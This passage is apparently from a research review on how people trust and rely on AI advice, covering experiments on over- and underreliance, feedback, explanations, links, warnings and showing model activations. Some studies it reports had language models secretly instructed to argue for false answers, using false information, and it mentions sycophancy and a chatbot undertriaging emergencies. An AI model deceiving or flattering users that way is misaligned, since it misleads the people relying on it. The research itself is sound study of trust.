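Both rows include the same 40 wrong answers that people adopted. Selection removes 900 right answers and, with them, 65 of the 69 cases in which people rejected a right answer. The experimenter therefore reports that people adopted ten times as many wrong answers as they rejected right ones (40 versus 4), although in the full set they rejected more right answers than they adopted wrong ones (69 versus 40).

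Many experiments on trust in AI select or create errors in this way, as Steyvers and colleagues did with trivia questions and Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. This gives researchers enough errors to study, and it needn't mislead readers if the researchers report $w$ and $r$ separately, because readers can then calculate the totals for any level of accuracy.

The correction is approximate because the questions left out may differ from those kept. A model probably gets many easy questions right, and people probably accept those answers more readily than right answers to hard questions. If so, the true number of rejections in the full set would be lower than 69.

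Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that doesn't depend on the mix of questions. It requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone can trust wrong answers too much and right answers too little at the same time, without their trust having to be judged too high or too low overall.

### Do the rates carry over to a more accurate model?

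The calculation assumes that people would treat a 95% accurate model's answers as they treated the answers of one that was right half the time. This hardly matters for wrong answers, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time can't lead people to adopt wrong answers in more than 5% of cases. But people could reject right answers in up to 95% of cases, so the claim that they would trust an accurate model too little depends on the assumption. If they rejected only 2% of its right answers, that would be 1.9% of all cases, and adopting wrong answers would again be the more common mistake.

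Jones and colleagues tested how reliance changes with accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.5. Hidden instructions set which answer it argued for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer, which they had given with little confidence.

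| The model's record | Adopted its fifth answer | Adopted it when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 96% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 71% |
| Always wrong | 61% | not reported |

The rates don't fully apply when people can see whether the model was right. Students who had seen four right answers adopted a false one more often than students who had seen two right and two wrong. They also adopted slightly more true answers, about 94% against 87%, calculated from the overall figures. At these rates, if the model is right half the time, people would adopt wrong answers in about 36% of cases and reject right ones in about 7%. With a 95% accurate model, those figures would be about 5% and 6%.

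So the imbalance at 50% remains, but the evidence for undertrust at 95% becomes very weak. The 94% represents about 15 of 16 students, so one more student rejecting a true answer would have doubled the rejection rate. The students had also seen a record with no mistakes. If chatbot users react to errors as the forecasters in the 2015 studies did, a few visible mistakes could make them reject more right answers than these students did.

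When the students didn't learn the correct answers, the model's record made little difference. In the paper's summary figures, adoption was 38% for a model that had always been right and 48% for one that had always been wrong. With feedback, it was 67% and 21%. The assumption is therefore safer for questions whose answers people never find out, such as a historical date, than for code that fails when it runs.

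### When people work with a system that is better than they are

Experiments that measure the final result avoid the need to count two kinds of mistake. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper gives the differences as Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, is measured in standard deviations.

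| Combination compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came from cases where the AI was better than the person.

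Those losses are evidence of underreliance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who always copied the AI would score the same as the AI, so overreliance alone can't make the combination do worse than the AI. That happens only when people replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones more often than they correct its mistakes.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier framework differently. In its summary, teams do worse than the AI working alone because people follow the AI's recommendations when their own judgement would be better. That mistake can explain why a team falls short of its best possible result, but not why it does worse than the AI.

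Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a study that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%, four points lower than if they had always followed its advice. At identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. As with the hotel reviews, the doctors who used GPT-4 scored lower (76%) than the model alone (92%).

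Results vary widely around the average, and the experiments include few or no chatbots like those of 2026. About 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options. On tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. The experiments also measure average scores, which treat every mistake as equally bad.

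### Which mistake costs more?

Let $H$ be the harm from adopting a wrong answer and $L$ the loss from rejecting a right one. Adopting wrong answers is the bigger problem overall if

$$(1-a)\,w\,H > a\,r\,L$$

At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, adopting wrong answers and rejecting right ones do equal total harm with a 95% accurate model if each adopted wrong answer does about 1.7 times as much harm as each rejected right one. With a 99% accurate model, the ratio is about 9. Many decisions have higher ratios than these. A lawyer who cites an invented case can face a fine, while one who needlessly drops a genuine citation usually loses little. In such cases, people may rely on a model too much even though they reject right answers more often than they adopt wrong ones.

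Rejecting a right answer can also be worse than accepting a wrong one. A person with a brain bleed who ignores correct advice to call an ambulance may die, while a healthy person who follows wrong advice to call one loses an evening and uses some of the hospital's time.

People can often check an answer instead of simply accepting or rejecting it, which makes doubt cheaper. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a person who rejected the right answer got the question wrong. Someone at home who doubts a right answer can look it up and lose only the time that takes. If a check takes time $C$ and always settles the matter, it is worthwhile whenever

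$$(1-p) \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. If a mistake would cost an hour and checking takes two minutes, she should check any answer with more than a one-in-thirty chance of being wrong. That means checking every answer from a model that is 95% accurate if she can't tell which ones are doubtful, and none from a model that is 99% accurate. An experimenter who recorded only whether she accepted the first model's answers at once would wrongly count her caution as underreliance.

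Gideon Nave sets a different standard, telling Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". People in his experiments got about 46% right by themselves. A highly accurate chatbot could greatly raise their scores and still fail this standard if it led some of them to miss questions they would have got right alone. Anyone who cares only about average accuracy should accept that trade, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. The trade is harder to accept when the rare harm is serious or falls on someone else, such as a patient or client.

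### How rising accuracy changes the question

As a model improves, people need to be much better at spotting its errors for their doubts to help. Rejecting an answer without checking it pays only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Even if people always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, this requires

$$\frac{\text{share of wrong answers rejected}}{\text{share of right answers rejected}} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

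If a model is right half the time, people can do better than always following it as long as they reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If it is 95% accurate, they have to reject wrong answers 19 times as often as right ones, and if it is 99% accurate, 99 times as often. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected wrong answers 2.8 times as often as right ones, enough to help with a model up to 73% accurate. With pay and feedback, the ratio was 5.4, enough for a model up to 84% accurate. Above those levels, people who couldn't check the answers would get more right by always following the model.

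Blind trust is still not a good general policy, because a model's accuracy varies with the kind of question. Google's summaries were right 91% of the time on a set of factual questions in February 2026, while ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of test emergencies. People who rely equally on both kinds of answer will trust the medical ones too much and perhaps the factual ones too little. Anyone who claims that the public trusts AI too much or too little therefore has to specify the kind of question and the mistakes people would make on it.

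As models become more accurate, the evidence also becomes harder to collect. If 450 people each answered seven questions with a 99% accurate model and consulted it on half of them, they would see only about 16 wrong answers in total. Researchers will have to keep planting errors or choosing questions that models get wrong, so their experiments will keep showing mostly overreliance, even for models that users more often rely on too little.

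## Does experience with chatbots make people better judges of them?

People who have asked a chatbot hundreds of questions have had many chances to learn how often it is right, provided they can find out which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters. In four preregistered experiments, they had people consult the same adviser five times and didn't always let them learn the correct answers.

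### Five conversations with the same adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Half of the questions were about physics, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was a language model in the first three experiments. It was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and it argued against the participant's answer in the fifth. For the first four, the researchers chose questions that the participant had answered with great confidence, two correctly and two wrongly. An adviser that was always right therefore argued against two confident mistakes, which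 should have impressed people.

Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they adapted. When the always-right adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With the always-wrong adviser, the share fell from 56% to 35%.

On the fifth question, which students had been unsure about, 61% still followed the always-wrong adviser, but the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Switching did little harm because even this adviser argued for the correct answer half of the time on this question. Across all groups, students got 51% of the fifth questions right before the conversation and 47% after it, but their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 out of 100.

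In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure but were never told the correct answers. On the fifth question, 90% adopted the always-right adviser's answer and 89% adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer.

These students did resist some of the errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted 83% of the always-right adviser's answers and 53% of the always-wrong adviser's. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). But on a question they were unsure about, they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If nobody confirms that they were right, they know only that they and the chatbot disagreed.

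### A good record makes errors more persuasive

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between two separate experiments. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer for the adviser's wrong one.

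| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so the record made no reliable difference to students who didn't learn the answers.

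Every figure in the table is also an overreliance rate. Students who had learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable adopted its one wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had an equally reliable adviser but never learned the correct answers. Feedback made the first group's trust better match the adviser's record, but it also made them more likely to follow the adviser when it was wrong.

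Following the adviser was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who has just learned that two of her confident answers were wrong, and that the adviser was right both times, has good reason to believe it the next time they disagree. This feedback improves people's calibration by teaching them how often the adviser is right, but it doesn't improve their discrimination, which is the ability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

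Shaw and Nave's participants did get better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they received pay and feedback, but people could often solve the study's reasoning puzzles by trying harder. The questions from Jones and colleagues were much harder to check by thinking.

The adviser's record also affected how students responded to hints, although conversations persuaded more students overall (42% against 17%). On the researchers' main measure, the record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. Students may therefore have learned how reliable the adviser was, as they would with an instrument, without gaining any special trust in it from conversation.

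### Trust in the chatbot starts high

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online. Of these, 263 made the decisions, while others acted as advisers and argued for assigned answers. Everyone who made decisions learned the correct answers.

On the fifth question, people adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers may not have explained correct answers well enough to benefit from having been right. When they argued for the truth, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. People didn't know whether their adviser was human, though 94% of those advised by GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was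 an AI.

In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After GPT-5 had given four correct answers, they switched 90% of the time, which is not a reliable increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

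The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. True answers are easier to defend, and most of the answers GPT-5 argued for in first conversations were true, compared with only about half in fifth conversations. In a fairer comparison, using only first conversations in which GPT-5 was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer, the share rose from 74% to 90%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A good record may therefore raise trust in a chatbot somewhat, but trust doesn't have much room to rise.

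The experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. The first three used students at one American university, and the fourth gave every group feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from those students. Nobody earned money for correct answers. The advisers were told to persuade people of false answers, using false information if necessary, whereas a chatbot usually makes mistakes without being told to. The participants also knew little about the answers, whereas a cook who asks a chatbot about recipes will notice more of its mistakes without feedback.

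### A run of confident mistakes

Visible errors can also reduce trust too much. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) simulated a question-answering system and showed people 60 of its answers, each with the system's confidence as a percentage. They made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won before seeing the next one.

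The simulated system was right 70% of the time. It gave its right answers between 45% and 85% confidence and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly. Participants who saw only answers with confidence in these ranges judged 89% to 92% correctly in different runs. With immediate feedback, then, people learned to use the percentages about as well as possible.

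Other participants saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more normal answers. They bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who saw no such errors. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the others. Five correct answers given with very low confidence did less harm.

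People's judgement recovered more than their bets did. In a follow-up that varied the number of confidently wrong answers, people who saw nine of them judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who saw none raised theirs from 6.6 to 6.8 cents. One confident error had no detectable effect on bets, but three or more did.

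The researchers treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system, but participants were betting on their own verdicts, so someone convinced an answer is wrong should also bet 10 cents. Low bets therefore mean that people were less sure whether to accept the answers, which isn't quite the same as thinking the system less accurate.

Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors were all in maths questions or all in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who sees a chatbot get sums wrong may likewise start to doubt its answers about history, even if those are excellent.

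After the errors, the system was as accurate as before, so people who remained wary trusted it too little, much like the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' study who had seen a model err. But feedback doesn't always reduce trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), which tested AI predictions, not a chatbot, people who learned the outcomes relied on the AI more over time, except after advice that had made their own prediction worse. The AI was more accurate than they were on average, so the overall increase in reliance was in the right direction.

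### Practice without correct answers

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with GPT-4o. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message about each problem. The study did not give them the correct answers.

| Out of 20 problems | Expected before the task | Estimated after it | Actual |
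|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by participants using ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Solved by ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants who used ChatGPT did better than people in an earlier study who solved the same 20 problems without AI and averaged 9.45 correct. But using it didn't lower their estimates of how well ChatGPT would do by itself. Their average estimate rose from 16.54 problems correct to 17.74, or about 89%, when ChatGPT actually got 68% right. The rise is weak evidence that their trust grew, because a few very high guesses probably distorted the averages. Their rating of ChatGPT's reasoning compared with other AI systems also rose, from the 70th percentile to the 76th.

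The participants were somewhat better at judging individual answers. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, and the AUC was 0.62. This is higher than the 0.59 for Steyvers and colleagues' trivia readers, but the two figures measure different things because these participants rated answers they had chosen themselves.

Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, in which they paid participants for judging their own performance accurately. Paying people therefore doesn't seem to be enough to correct their estimates. Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. A second question might reveal a contradiction, which would at least hint that something was wrong.

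People sometimes underestimate their scores after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six test questions they would get right. They underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions if they had worked without AI and by 0.53 if they had worked with it, and the differences between groups were not significant. Feedback about their own thinking (metacognitive feedback) made no significant difference either. These predictions were about people's own scores, not the AI's, so they don't contradict the finding that people overrated ChatGPT.

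### Does knowing more about AI help?

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, and they did no better on the problems. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. Because the questionnaire relied on people's descriptions of their own knowledge, someone who overrates her test scores may also overrate her understanding of AI, which would produce the correlation even if real knowledge made no difference. The result is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't protect people from overestimating their scores, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes them worse judges.

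Experiments that teach people about AI give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons in AI literacy helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint in which a short course didn't reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Both results may be right, because managing one's use of a chatbot and resisting its wrong answers are different skills.

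In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right on their own but were no harder to persuade. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about four percentage points for each standard deviation.

Advice to check sources may also teach people little if the chatbot does the checking. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* quotes one participant in an experiment who said the chatbots had stressed checking multiple sources but hadn't taught them much about exploring the context of images. This is only one person's remark, but asking a chatbot questions is different from practising how to check its answers.

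### Why users' higher trust doesn't show what use does

In surveys, chatbot users trust chatbots more than non-users do. For news, 44% of users trust them, compared with 17% of non-users. This gap can arise because people who trust chatbots choose to use them.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. Of 1,000 people, half expect it to be right 90% of the time and half expect 50%. If 300 of the optimists use it and only 50 of the sceptics do, users expect an accuracy of 84% on average and non-users 62%. Users trust the chatbot more than non-users do, and their average estimate is closer to its actual accuracy, although nobody has learned anything from using it.

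Surveys can also mislead because people who lose trust in chatbots may stop using them. Suppose 100 people start out expecting 80% accuracy, and 30 of them catch serious mistakes, lower their expectation to 40% and quit. The other 70 still expect 80%. A survey would find much higher trust among current users than among former ones, even though experience had lowered the group's average expectation from 80% to 68%.

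*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found a statistically significant difference in trust only between people who reported occasional exposure to AI-generated text and those who reported very regular exposure. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it could reflect who chooses to use AI rather than an effect of exposure.

Repeated surveys avoid only some of these problems. Developers' trust in AI output fell while more of them started using the tools, but both the respondents and the models changed from year to year. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for months, giving a randomly chosen group access to a chatbot, and regularly asking participants how likely particular answers are to be right. They could then compare those estimates with experts' verdicts on the same answers.

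The long-term company records that He and colleagues analysed show how often people reviewed AI code, but not how likely they thought it was to be correct. METR's trial comes closer to measuring such beliefs, because its developers estimated how AI had affected their speed after working with it for up to several months. But they couldn't easily have learned that it had slowed them down, since they never saw how long the same task would have taken them without AI.

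### What users find out

These results fit together if experience improves people's judgement only when they learn which answers were wrong. How far off they will be depends on the share of errors they discover. Let $a$ be a chatbot's accuracy and $s$ the share of its wrong answers that a user finds out about. If she assumes that all the other answers were right, the accuracy she experiences is

$$\text{apparent accuracy} = 1 - (1-a)\,s$$

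If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user discovers nine out of ten of its errors, it will seem right 82% of the time. If she discovers a quarter of them, it will seem right 95% of the time. More use will make her more certain of the 95% figure but will not bring that figure closer to 80%. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students discovered almost none of the errors on the hard fifth question, and they treated advisers with opposite records alike.

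The share of a chatbot's errors that a user discovers varies by task, even for the same person. A programmer's experience could teach her to judge whether generated code will run but not whether it is secure. A patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice can't tell whether the advice was right or the illness would have passed anyway. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about financial and career advice, where the outcome arrives late and depends on many other things.

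Users can create some of the missing feedback themselves by checking a random sample of the answers they have received, including those that looked fine. If a user properly checks 20 answers and finds four wrong, the chatbot's accuracy on her kind of question is probably between 58% and 92%. That range is wide, but if her experience had suggested 95%, she can see that she has been trusting the chatbot too much.

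## Which changes to an answer or its interface bring trust closer to accuracy?

Few users will check 20 of a chatbot's answers by hand to find out how often it is wrong, so researchers have tried changing what users see by adding explanations, links, warnings, coloured highlighting or buttons for checking a claim. Such a change helps people judge answers better only if it lowers their reliance on wrong answers more than their reliance on right ones.

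Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a reader adopts 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A warning makes her more wary of every answer and lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. A more useful change would mainly lower the rate at which she adopts wrong answers.

| | Right answers adopted, out of 80 | Wrong answers adopted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
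| Warning that lowers all trust equally | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| More useful change | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) |

The warning stops the user from relying on four wrong answers and 16 right ones. A researcher who measured only overreliance would still call it a success. The warning could also make her average confidence match the chatbot's accuracy without helping her tell which answers are wrong.

A change that passes this test can still leave people worse off if the model is usually right, because a small loss on many right answers can outweigh a large gain on a few wrong ones.

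### Explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether 20 claims each were true or false, with one of five kinds of help. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, using facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw besides the claim | People correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | People correct when it was wrong |
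|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Compared with passages, explanations made people 8 points more accurate when GPT-3.5's verdict was right but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so they did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was about the same (74% with explanations, 73% with passages) because GPT-3.5 was usually right. People took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. At these rates, people would be more accurate with explanations than with passages whenever the model is right more than about 70% of the time.

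Arguments for both sides passed the test but didn't help overall. Compared with a single explanation, they raised people's accuracy by 21 points when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. If GPT-3.5 is right on 78 of every 100 claims, people make about 5 more correct judgements where it is wrong and 11 fewer where it is right. The model could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, its supporting argument repeated that he ranks third, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

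*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links separately with 308 people. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. Participants saw prepared responses from "Theta", a made-up assistant that was right half the time. GPT-4o wrote the text, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity.

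| Theta's response | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people adopted wrong ones more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that mislead most people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers don't report the difference between the two increases as significant.

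Links brought trust closer to accuracy, because people adopted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links raised reliance on right answers by another 6.5 points and on wrong answers by 8.7 points. At these rates, adding the explanation would leave people with more correct answers than links alone if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A developer who cares mainly about rare, serious mistakes should leave the explanation out, and one who cares about average accuracy should probably keep it.

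Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models explain a forecasting model's predictions of electricity use to judges, which were language models standing in for people. The explanations raised the judges' confidence but didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. Text with no useful content also raised their confidence. With models as judges, the study is only weak evidence about human readers.

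### Links that people open, and contradictions they notice

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, which is better than citation audits find in many products. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, only 37.0% of people who opened a link got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain some of the gap.

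Adding links also made people more confident when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation. Their average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those final answers were wrong.

Asking the chatbot to reconsider helped even less. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

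Some people notice when an explanation contradicts itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People adopted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Si and colleagues also found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people overruled a wrong explanation.

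Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. Highlighting them would probably make people reject some correct answers too, as flawed reasoning did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three common remedies on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

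One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw advice with uncertain words coloured, red where GPT-4o had given the word a probability below about 37% and pink where the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

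| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% |

All three remedies reduced reliance on wrong advice, but colouring reduced reliance on right advice almost as much, as the warning did in the first example. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04), and not for the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be luck. None of the remedies made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

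The colours may have failed because they marked the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can give a word a low probability because the same point could be phrased in several ways, even if the point itself is not in doubt. People who saw the colours rated ChatGPT as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more after they relied on the advice wrongly than after they relied on it correctly. People in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues learned to use a system's confidence percentages well, but they found out after every answer whether they had been right. Wording matched to the model's confidence, which expresses doubt about the whole answer instead of single words, also helped in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues.

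### Warnings that lower trust but not reliance

Other tests of warnings are less encouraging than the result for logic questions. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reported that such disclaimers failed in a randomised trial on clinical decision-making.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers warned people in advance about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of false claims generated by AI on their reasoning. Judged by reliance, this is worse than a warning that lowers both equally.

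Warnings might still help if they led people to check the answers. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections, and randomly varied whether an answer had a disclaimer or cited sources. Neither made people significantly more likely to choose to verify the answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People mostly wanted to check answers they already doubted. The experiment measured intentions, which tend to overstate how often people check.

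### Making people answer first

Bo and colleagues required everyone in their experiment to answer before seeing any advice. This requirement is itself a remedy for overreliance, since it gives people their own answer to compare with the advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which it reduced overreliance and could improve the joint performance of people and AI.

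Answering before seeing the advice may also make people keep their own mistakes. The dermatologists who used Llama 4 Scout also answered first, and their more common mistake was to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. Neither that study nor the one by Bo and colleagues had a group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show whether answering first increased underreliance or reduced overreliance. People who answered first and saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions.

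Withholding the answer makes people think after they see the advice. In the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also took much longer to use the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort, which would explain why more people ignored both good and bad advice.

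### Conversational style and buttons for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how much people believe it. They told 477 people that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to people being less likely to think of a conversational assistant as a machine with a machine's limitations.

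The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four interfaces: no way to verify the answer, a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before continuing. The icon did not lower trust. According to Penn State's announcement by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

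The people who chose to click may have been suspicious already, as Knor and colleagues' results suggest, so some of the fall in trust may not be due to the check. The compulsory button avoids this problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether the buttons also lower trust in true answers. Including true answers would distinguish a tool that confirms true answers and refutes false ones from a tool that merely makes people suspicious.

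A conversational style adds no information about whether an answer is correct, so a plainer style would probably lower trust in both right and wrong answers. This would help people who use a chatbot they trust too much and harm people who use one they trust too little.

### Showing a model's internal signals

Users could judge a model by measurements of what happens inside it instead of by its text. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents a chat window that shows such measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The window displays six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

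To find a trait, the researchers prompted the model to show it and then to show its opposite, recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in each case, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The trait's score is how far the model's activations $\mathbf{a}$, just before it replies, extend in that direction:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

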